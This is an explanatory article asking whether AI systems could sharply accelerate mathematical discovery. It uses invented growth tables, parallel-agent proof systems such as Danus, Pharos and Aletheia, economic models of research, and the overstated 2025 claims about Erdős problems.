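# Could AI systems cause a phase transition in mathematical and physical discovery?

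## What would a phase transition in discovery be?

A phase transition in discovery would be a sharp, lasting change in how fast researchers find things out or in the kind of problem they can solve. The phrase comes from physics, where gradual heating can cause an abrupt change of state, as when water reaches 100 °C and begins to turn to steam. Some researchers expect AI systems to cause a similar change in mathematics and perhaps in physics.

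To tell whether a phase transition is happening, we can track the rate of discovery, which is the number of new, correct and significant results that enter public knowledge per unit of time. This excludes forgotten proofs that someone finds again, proofs with gaps, and the thousandth small variation on a known theorem, which may be new and correct but not significant.

A phase transition would be easier to look for in mathematics, because a computer can often check whether a proof is correct. A theory in physics also has to agree with measurements, which take time and equipment.

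### From open problem to checked proof

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no correct answer in the literature. Problems in school competitions are not open, because somebody already knows the answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* makes this point about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI models shocked mathematicians in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems.

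A small open problem from graph theory, the study of networks, can introduce the rest of the vocabulary. A network is a set of points with lines connecting certain pairs. Given two numbers, *s* and *t*, a network is good if it has no *s* points with a line between every pair, and no *t* points without any line between them. Some good networks stop being good whenever a single line is added or removed. The pentagon is one, with *s* and *t* both equal to 3. In 1980 two mathematicians asked whether there were others. Two more found three others and asked in 1982 whether there were any beyond those. The question then lay dormant until *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) proved that there are infinitely many.

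Their approach involved a conjecture, which is a statement thought to be probably true but not yet proved. Computer searches with *s* fixed at 4 had produced nine balanced networks, one for each *t* from 4 to 12. ChatGPT found that each had exactly 6*t* − 11 points and, after some false starts, produced a single rule for drawing the lines. The claim that the rule also works for every larger *t* was a conjecture. Nine successes can't prove it, because the tenth case might fail, and a single failure (a counterexample) would disprove it.

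A proof covers all the cases at once. It is a chain of steps from accepted facts to the statement being proved, and each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the early builders of theorem-proving programs saw the task as a search in which the known facts are the starting position, each rule of inference is a possible move, and the theorem is the goal. The possible moves multiply at every step, so finding a proof takes a lot of work and may fail. Checking a written proof is comparatively easy and gives a certain answer. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) treats this asymmetry as the organising fact of the whole subject.

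Language models have changed the search side. A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text and code to continue a passage plausibly, including a passage of mathematics. A plausible proof can still be wrong, and Przybocki and colleagues call such models notorious for proofs with subtle errors. An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands can run at once. Separate instances can also check each other's work. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, an amateur who has used ChatGPT on problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, takes a solution from one instance, asks a fresh one to check it, and repeats the cycle until he gets something workable.

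A check by a second language model can still miss a mistake. A check in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is much stricter. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that people write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them mechanically. If one step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel is deliberately small, and a reader who trusts it needn't trust whoever, or whatever, wrote the proof. Translating an argument into this form is called formalisation, and it used to be slow, specialised work. For the balanced networks, Google's Gemini wrote out a very detailed version of the proof, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into more than a thousand lines of Lean on its second attempt.

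A Lean check establishes that a statement, as written in code, follows from Lean's rules and the definitions in use. Someone still has to confirm that the coded statement is the one mathematicians meant. A proof can also pass without anyone understanding it or caring about the result.

### Three readings

A phase transition in discovery can mean at least three things, and the differences are easiest to see with numbers. In the invented example below, a field publishes 100 results in year 1, its output grows by 5% a year, and capable AI systems arrive at the start of year 5.

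| Invented yearly counts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no AI) | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 128 | 134 | 141 |
| Jump in the yearly number | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 174 | 260 | 273 | 287 |
| Lasting rise in the growth rate | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 174 | 260 | 391 | 586 |
| Change in what is solvable: all results | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 128 | 134 | 141 |
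| Change in what is solvable: results on long-resistant problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Temporary burst | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 174 | 260 | 160 | 141 |

In the second row, the field takes two years to adopt the new tools, settles at about twice its baseline, and then returns to growing at 5% a year. In the third row, growth rises to 50% a year and stays there. If the yearly count is N₀(1 + *g*)^*t*, where *t* now stands for years, the jump in the second row multiplies N₀ without changing *g*, while the change in the third row raises *g*. Ten years of growth at 5% multiplies the count by about 1.6, and ten years at 50% multiplies it by about 58, so treating evidence for a jump as evidence for faster growth is a very large mistake.

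The change in what is solvable needn't affect the total number of results. The field still publishes its 122 and 128 results, but a few of them now settle problems from a fixed list that had defeated every earlier attempt. This could also happen alongside a jump or a rise in growth, so a count of all results can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Someone has to judge whether each problem had really resisted the available methods or whether nobody competent had spent a month on it. The phrase "solvable at all" also involves a counterfactual, because a human might have solved the problem the following year.

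An observer at the end of year 6, whose two most recent counts are 174 and 260, can't tell whether they are seeing the jump, the rise in growth or the temporary burst, because the three rows are identical up to that point. They differ in year 7, when the count is 273 for the jump, 391 for the rise in growth and 160 for the burst. The burst isn't a phase transition, since it doesn't last, but it is a realistic possibility. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". If a field has a backlog of neglected, fairly easy problems, a new tool will clear it quickly and the count will then fall back, unless the tool improves fast enough to start solving the next-hardest problems.

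Observers of the real field are in roughly the same position as this invented observer. Tao calls 2025 the year in which AI became useful for many different mathematical tasks, which leaves less than two years of relevant data at the end of 2026. Testing the claims about growth takes more years of data than that. The claim about solvability can be tested with less, because one proof of a problem that was truly out of reach is already some evidence, though five such proofs in two years would be little help in predicting how much of the list will be solved.

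### What models can do and what the field discovers

All three readings are also ambiguous about whether the change is in what AI models can do or in how much a field discovers. In August 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that many mathematicians had hailed recent events as "a phase transition in the mathematical capability of AI models". The events were an OpenAI model's counterexample, announced in May, to a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane, and ten further advances that OpenAI announced on 1 August. Taken literally, the phrase describes the models and leaves open whether mathematics as a whole is discovering more.

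Capability can change abruptly even when models improve gradually. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right independently, with no chance to repair an error. At 95% reliability per step, it completes the proof about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Real models do go back and repair errors, so this example is oversimplified, but it shows how a modest improvement can make a whole class of hopeless problems routine. The balanced networks are a real but minor example of such a threshold. When ChatGPT-5.1 Pro was the current version, ChatGPT found the rule but couldn't prove that it worked. Przybocki and colleagues returned to the problem after the release of ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, and this time ChatGPT produced a proof.

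For the rate of discovery to rise, someone with access to the model also has to aim it at a worthwhile problem, and the answer has to survive checking and reach people who can use it. Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, was surprised that, up to May 2026, most new results on them had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. The AI companies had stronger models in-house, so output depended on attention and patience as well as capability.

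Bloom also complains of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao warned more generally at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that proofs, once scarce, could start arriving faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Lean reduces the reviewing work by checking that proofs are correct, but it doesn't help people understand them. The extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, whose machine-checked proof of November 2026 no human yet fully understands, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is debatable whether such a proof enters public knowledge when it is released or only once somebody can explain it.

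The number of problems marked as solved can also rise without any improvement in AI models. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed status from open to solved, but some had been solved years earlier, and the change recorded only that somebody had found or verified the old proof. Bloom then added a comments section, and strangers began to collaborate. A graph of problems marked as solved would show both effects.

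### Gowers's prediction and Patel's question

Computers contributed to proofs for decades before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, after human reasoning had reduced the problem to a finite number of cases that a computer could check. Twenty years later William McCune's program EQP settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes work of this kind as more or less brute-force search.

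That was the state of the art in 2000, when the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers forecast two stages. The first would be a golden age in which computers did the duller parts of research and left the deep ideas to people. But he wrote that "such a golden age, if it occurs, is unlikely to last for long", because within the century computers would prove theorems so well that "the practice of pure mathematical research will be completely revolutionized". Przybocki and colleagues believe that the first stage is now beginning, and they offer their paper as a glimpse of it. Twice since his forecast, GPT 5.6 Pro has solved at the first attempt a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time.

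His forecast concerned how mathematicians would work and gave no rate. A revolution in practice could happen under any of the invented series above. He now worries that the literature may grow enormously within a decade or two without any human community really understanding it, which would be a rather bleak transition in output.

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Questions about the Future of AI* what to make of models that had memorised basically every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single new discovery. He had put the same question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, more than a year earlier. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would keep noticing pairs of facts that together imply a third. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of facts, so a thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs and two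 thousand make about two million. He found it implausible that humans had exhausted them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a thinker notices a connection between two ideas only when both are in mind at once, which is rare because there are far too many possible pairs. Patel answered that humans still make such connections, despite knowing much less than the models do. Gwern suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* that the explanation is more mechanical, because a model runs only when a user gives it a task and does not search through pairs of ideas in the background, as a human brain seems to.

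Patel saw that his question could support two conclusions. A sceptic can take the missing discoveries as a sign that the models lack something essential to intelligence. But if the models already have the knowledge and lack only some other ingredient, supplying it might lead to a great many discoveries at once, which is close to the core of the case for a phase transition. The question's premise no longer holds, because the counterexample of May 2026 used tools from algebraic number theory on a geometry problem where nobody had used them successfully before, which is the sort of connection Patel had found missing.

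The case for a sharp change rests on three proposed mechanisms. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at the same time to work on many problems, or to try many approaches to one problem. A model can retrieve relevant results from across the literature, including fields that a given specialist has never read. And a system can repeatedly generate candidate statements, proofs and counterexamples and have a machine check them, without waiting for a human referee.

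## How much could many copies working in parallel add?

A mathematician needs years of study to reach the frontier of a subject and can then work on only a few problems at a time. Once a company has trained a model, it can start another copy immediately and pay only for the computing. The argument that parallel copies could cause a sharp change rests on this difference. It assumes that copies are cheap, that there are plenty of problems for them to work on, and that every copy can use what any other copy has found. If all three are true, a company could multiply the research effort in mathematics by a hundred or a thousand without educating more mathematicians.

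Copies seem to be cheap. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) gives a new proof of a theorem in geometry. The proof came from Pharos, a system in which seven instances of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra search for a proof while others plan and check the work. The search took 20 hours and used slightly less than twice the weekly allowance of a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. The computing may cost more than a subscriber pays for it, but even several times that price would be small compared with a researcher's salary.

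The copies would also have plenty of problems to work on, but there may be too few good ones, and elementary results add little to the rate of discovery. Google DeepMind tried its Aletheia system on 700 questions that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the questions it solved were quite elementary, despite having been open for decades.

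Sharing results works well in principle, because a thousand copies can build on the same lemma at once. But the copies also share any mistakes in those results. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from which Pharos took much of its design. In one Danus run, a faulty definition from a published paper entered the argument, and fixing the error meant withdrawing 23 results that the system had already accepted.

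A company can use its copies in two ways. It can give each copy a different problem, so the copies hardly need to communicate. Twice as many copies then get through twice as many problems, until the list runs out. Or it can put all the copies on one hard problem, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it set a large swarm of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The copies can then make separate attempts or divide the work.

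### Separate attempts at one problem

Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore be very useful if somebody can pick out the correct attempt, but that may be hard. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, 100 attempts will produce, on average, one good proof and about five bad ones that the checker also accepts.

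The benefit of running many copies on a collection of problems depends a lot on how the chance of success varies from problem to problem. In both of the invented collections below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Attempts at each problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved if every problem has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Share solved if one problem in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

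In the second collection, the system soon solves everything within its reach and then stops, so a million attempts solve no more problems than a thousand do. If only a share *f* of the problems is within a model's reach, no number of copies will solve more than *f*. One attempt at each problem isn't enough to tell the two collections apart. So if a company reports that its model solves 1% of open problems on the first try, that figure doesn't show how many it would solve with a thousand tries.

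Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places, because they have the same training and often the same sources. In one Danus run, seven workers settled every case of a problem except one. A human expert found that the system had misread a condition in a PDF, reading "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3". Seventy workers with the same misreading would probably have got stuck on the same case. Varying the attempts helps, which is partly why Danus runs about half its workers at a lower effort setting.

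Feng and colleagues measured how extra computation affects the accuracy of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel. They gave it 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, switched off its tools, and ran it once on each problem at each computation setting. Human experts graded the proofs. Accuracy rose substantially as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. On a set of PhD-level exercises, accuracy also rose, but it levelled off at a much lower score.

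Performance would plateau like this if the remaining problems were beyond the model's reach. But Deep Think's parallel ideas aren't strictly separate attempts, and the plateau could also come from difficulty choosing the best of them.

The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version's scores on olympiad-style problems with about a hundredth of the computation, so on these problems six months of development helped as much as a hundredfold increase in copies. The team still concluded that extra computation alone wouldn't be enough for research, and built Aletheia, in which one component writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. Aletheia scored 95.1% on the olympiad-style problems and beat Deep Think with the same base model at every amount of computation tested. On the PhD-level exercises, it offered solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions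 were right.

These exercises all have known answers. There is much less evidence from research problems, but Feng and colleagues describe one case, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry that three mathematicians had already calculated. At first no model could find the constants. The attempts visibly improved as the researchers added computation, and eventually the version of Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad found them, using an argument that the mathematicians preferred to their own.

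### Copies working as a team

Seven workers given the same problem don't automatically work together. In Rethlas, the predecessor of Danus, one instance writes a complete draft of a proof, another checks it, and the cycle repeats until the checker accepts it. According to Liu and colleagues, simply adding writers to this arrangement fails because they all have to edit the same document and interfere with one another's work.

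Danus replaces the document with a graph of facts. Each fact is a statement with a proof that a separate checker has accepted, and the graph records which earlier facts the proof uses. A worker can take one small claim, look up only the facts it needs, and add its result without disrupting other workers. Every hour or two, a main agent reviews progress and moves workers between approaches. A shared record of failed attempts helps workers avoid repeating them.

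The closest comparison between one worker and seven involved a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of independence among vectors. Both systems had the same prompt and used the same models as workers and checkers. Rethlas, with one worker, failed in all three attempts because it kept confusing closely related notions. Danus, with seven, solved the problem in about five days. Its workers established 3,157 facts. Liu and colleagues report that the theorem needed 664 of them, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives 499.

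That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single problem, and Danus had a planner and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger model, in addition to the extra workers. The researchers also knew in advance that a solution existed, because they had picked the problem after a colleague told them that he had solved it and that GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't.

Pharos is a redesign of Danus for stronger models. Its workers spend one to two hours on each fact, compared with roughly ten minutes in Danus, and its main agent keeps a running list of every route and whether it is still making progress. Guo and Xie gave it a question about rational curves, which are curves whose coordinates can be written as ratios of polynomials in a single parameter. A 1986 theorem guarantees that certain shapes contain such curves. Its classical proof works partly in number systems where adding together a prime number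 of 1s gives 0, and Guo and Xie wanted a different kind of proof.

Guo and Xie had written up their failed approaches so that the system could avoid them. About nineteen hours into the run, they received a progress report that proposed exactly those approaches, and they suggested stopping. The Pharos team had a rule to continue while any direction looked promising, so it let the system run, and an hour later the system had a proof. Guo and Xie learned only then that their notes had been missing from the run. By the end, Pharos had explored seven main routes and 30 smaller ones. The proof used four of the 273 checked facts it had accumulated.

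*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* sets this run beside several others from 2026. Four of the comparisons involve proving or disproving a statement:

| Problem | Model alone | With the system | Workers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas, GPT-5.5: correct proof | 1 | 44 min |
| Matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas, GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample | 1 | 4 h 59 min |
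| Matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus, GPT-5.5: solved | 7 | about 5 days |
| Rational curves | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos, GPT-6 Astra: new proof | 7 | 19 h 57 min |

The models clearly achieved more in these systems than in a chat window, but it is much less clear that the number of copies was responsible. In the first two rows, Rethlas had only one main worker, and the gain seems to have come from a separate checker and a longer run. The "Ultra" setting runs more subagents in parallel, so the losing side in the second row may have had more copies than Rethlas.

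The person who wrote the notes also helped build these systems and chose the cases, and nobody matched the computation on the two sides. A fairer test would fix a list of problems in advance and give the unaided model the same amount of computation, spent on separate attempts. That would show how much of the gain comes from teamwork and how much from making more attempts.

Liu and colleagues are cautious about adding workers. In their experience, more workers help when a path to the solution exists and they only have to find it. When a problem needs an idea that no single call to the model would propose, the system keeps repeating itself without making progress. They saw this with a problem about foliations, which are ways of slicing a geometric space into layers. Danus divided the problem into five classes and solved three of them by a method the experts hadn't expected. It then got stuck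 on the other two until one of the experts suggested a simple approach they already had.

### Steps that must happen in order

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on parallel computing that applies to any job in which some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, *N* workers finish

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one. With *s* = 10%, 100 workers are about 9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast.

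AI copies working on one problem face this limit just as people do. The longest chain in the Danus matroid run had 54 facts, each relying on the one before. If all 3,157 facts had taken equally long to prove, unlimited workers could have produced them only about eight times faster than seven workers did.

The logical chain in the Pharos run was short, but completing it took almost 20 hours. The system proved one of its four useful facts after 1 hour 27 minutes and used it to prove another at 5 hours 42 minutes. A worker began testing the main new idea on special cases only after about 14 hours. That idea led to a fact the system proved at 19 hours 46 minutes, and combining this fact with the earlier work took 11 more minutes. The new fact relied on none of the others, so in principle a worker could have started on it in the first hour. But the Pharos team attributes the idea behind it to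 lessons from many hours on conventional routes, and a hundred fresh workers would not have had those lessons.

A second run supports this reading. Given the experts' notes from the start, Pharos reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours 38 minutes. The proof used none of the directions in the notes, but testing them exposed the main obstacle much sooner. With only one pair of runs to compare, though, the difference could be due to luck.

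Human checking also takes time. Liu and colleagues report that experts typically needed a week or two to check what Danus produced in a day or two. If the search takes two days and the check takes ten, even an instant search would only shorten the process from 12 days to 10. Copies can do part of the checking. About fifteen agents at a time wrote a Lean version of the Pharos proof within a week, for almost $50,000. People still have to check the formal statements, and stating just the main theorem correctly takes about 15,600 lines.

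Copies that work on separate problems don't have to wait for one another, so Amdahl's law doesn't limit the search. But if they finish a thousand proofs in the same week, the same few experts still have to check them all.

### From one problem to a whole field

The economists Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, model the output of new ideas as proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is research effort and λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A hundred times the effort gives a hundred times the output if λ = 1, but only ten times if λ = 0.5. A λ below 1 reflects duplicated effort, which they call the "stepping on toes" effect. For example, two researchers may make the same discovery by accident, or rival firms may race for the same patent.

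Copies controlled by one company have no reason to run patent races against each other, and a shared memory should prevent much of their accidental duplication. It doesn't prevent all of it, as part of the Danus matroid run went into independently re-deriving one of its own results. Different companies are as likely as ever to duplicate each other's work. Days after OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture in May 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker one. Identical copies may also duplicate more work than people do, because people with different educations try different things. So λ could be higher or lower for AI copies than for human researchers, depending on how well someone organises them.

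Even without duplication, a field may need more and more effort to keep discovering at the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density, for example, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This problem should affect AI copies too, because running more of them doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. It is less certain that the problem is as severe in pure mathematics, because the evidence comes from industry and a new mathematical method can suddenly make a whole group of old problems easier.

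The same family of models helps distinguish a one-time jump in output from a lasting rise in growth. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposes a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. For AI, the counterpart would be growth in the number of copies. Suppose λ = 0.5 and ideas do not get harder to find. A single hundredfold increase in research effort would then raise yearly output tenfold, after which growth would return to its old rate. To keep output growing by 50% a year, effort would have to grow by a factor of 2.25 every year, or more than 3,000-fold in ten years. If ideas do get harder to find, effort would have to grow faster still.

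More efficient models could supply some of that growth. If an attempt needs a hundredth of the computation, the same machines can make a hundred times as many attempts, and Deep Think's efficiency improved by about that much in six months. But that figure comes from olympiad-style problems, and a company can't count on repeating it every year. Extra attempts also don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving, so for a fixed list of problems λ would fall towards zero as the system approached its ceiling.

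## What does knowing the whole literature add?

A model that can recall published results could make the kind of discovery Patel had expected, in which two known facts imply a third that nobody has noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, drew attention to such cases in 1986 and called them "undiscovered public knowledge".

His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Some papers reported that people with the condition tend to have unusually thick blood, with platelets that clump easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two sets of papers didn't cite each other, but together they suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, an idea Swanson had not seen anyone propose.

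Swanson worked this out by hand. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered it semi-automatically from simple assertions that software had extracted from biomedical papers. But they knew in advance which hypothesis they were looking for. A program without that knowledge would have to pick the hypothesis out from a great many useless connections.

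The hypothesis also needed a test. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not for the others. Mathematics can be easier in this respect. If one paper proves that A implies B and another proves that B implies C, it follows without further testing that A implies C.

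### How many combinations are there?

The count that applied to Patel's facts also applies to techniques. Each of *n* techniques has *n* − 1 possible partners, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

A hundred techniques make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500.

Most of the extra pairs cross between fields. Suppose the thousand techniques come from ten fields with a hundred each. Ten specialists who each know one field can together see 49,500 pairs. The other 450,000 pairs join techniques from different fields, so no specialist knows both halves. A model trained on all ten fields has both, although a random pair from distant fields is probably less likely to be useful than a pair from the same field.

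In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on combinations like these. He compared research to plant breeding, where each successful cross of existing varieties adds a new one that breeders can then cross with all the others.

This feedback can produce a threshold. Suppose one pair in 500 yields a useful new technique, and researchers try every pair. In a field with 100 techniques, a new one creates 100 new pairs, which yield 0.2 further techniques on average, so the chain soon dies out. In a field with 1,000 techniques, a new one yields two more on average, each of those yields at least two more, and the number of techniques explodes. The threshold in this example is 500 techniques. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation quite well.

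But somebody has to try the pairs, and at a week each, 499,500 pairs would take one researcher almost 10,000 years. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the work of turning possible ideas into usable ones, because there are more than enough possible ideas. Thousands of AI instances could do some of that work, but they would waste most of their effort if they chose pairs at random.

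The share of pairs worth trying may be tiny. If it is one in 10,000, the 499,500 pairs contain about 50 good ones. If a model then picks out the 5,000 most promising pairs, and these include 40 of the 50, the success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 125. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, argue that AI could raise the rate of discovery by predicting which combinations have the most potential. They model a researcher's access to knowledge separately from the tendency of good ideas to run out, so better access needn't make up for scarcer ideas.

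Agrawal, McHale and Oettl extended the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, where researchers use a model's predictions to decide which costly tests to run first. In *Superhuman science* (2022), they found that better predictions can increase or decrease the demand for testing. A good ranking may lead researchers to a success sooner, so they need fewer tests. It may also make it worth starting projects that nobody would have attempted before, which means more tests.

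More pairs also don't guarantee much better results. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which very valuable ideas are extremely rare. For example, if the value of a pair follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of 4,950 pairs has an expected value of about 9.1, and the best of 499,500 about 13.7. About a hundred times as many pairs makes the best one only about 50% more valuable. In Jones's model, explosive growth in the number of combinations can produce ordinary, steady economic growth.

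### The announcement of October 2025

Early evidence about AI and the mathematical literature came from AI finding answers already in print, a simpler task than combining ideas. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, this started one evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers, looked too easy to still be open, so he gave it to ChatGPT, which found a paper containing the answer.

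Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI, and they used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open. They found published solutions to ten, including Problem 339, and partial progress on about ten more.

Sellke's announcement accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". The Decoder reports Bloom as saying that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. After Sellke's announcement, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Demis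 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still impressive. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, though many of these researchers work at OpenAI and they chose which cases to present. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot. The paper that settles Problem 515 uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to Problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated. A keyword search would probably have missed the last two solutions.

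A similar mistake happened at Christmas, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained with GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own before any human. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had solved the problem. That paper predates the 1980 book in which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the question.

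### 700 problems marked open

Barreto was also on the team that tested Google DeepMind's Aletheia on 700 problems from Bloom's site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team narrowed down Aletheia's output, first with an AI checker and then with human experts.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
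| Candidate answers after the AI check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade clearly | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers with no known earlier solution | 5 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were correct only on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, which often made the question trivial.

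The team found earlier solutions in the literature for eight of the 13 useful answers. Quanta Magazine counts nine old solutions and four new ones, probably because the team later reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery. The solution to that problem is well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise.

Some of the apparently new answers relied heavily on recall. Problem 652 concerns *n* points in the plane and the number of different distances from each point to the others. Erdős asked, in effect, whether the *k*th smallest of these counts, divided by √*n*, must grow without limit as *k* increases. Aletheia drew circles around each of the *k* points with the smallest counts, one for every distance, so that every other point lies on *k* of the circles. It then applied a 1998 theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir that limits how often points and circles can meet, so there must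 be many circles and therefore many distances.

Aletheia had recalled the theorem imperfectly. It cited a 1992 version that the team couldn't find and gave the wrong exponents, which people had to correct. The argument still worked. The team describes it as an immediate reduction to the literature, so little work remained once someone thought of the theorem.

Another answer, to Problem 654, suggests that nobody had thought very hard about the question. The problem is whether any set of points with no four on a circle must contain a point whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting points on two perpendicular lines, at distances from the crossing that are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other. Erdős had admitted that his suggestion was "perhaps too optimistic".

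Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A problem that Erdős posed in 1980 can remain open for 45 years without any serious attempt, so its age is weak evidence of its difficulty. To show that a problem has resisted serious effort, someone has to identify competent people who worked on it, the methods they tried and where those methods failed, none of which is recorded in a database label.

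For the same reason, 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include both new solutions and ones retrieved from the literature, and that nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

### Published arguments without their sources

A reader can see that a result isn't new when a model cites the old paper, but this is much harder to tell when the model gives the argument without the citation. Bubeck and colleagues include an example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 gave an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that matched the bound, so they thought they had completely solved the problem. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published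 the same result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his. When they asked a fresh instance of GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it found Alon's paper.

This can happen because training changes a model's internal numbers without recording which paper affected which number, so the model may reproduce an argument without any link to the person who wrote it. The model may also have worked out the argument independently, as people often do, and the finished proof can look the same either way.

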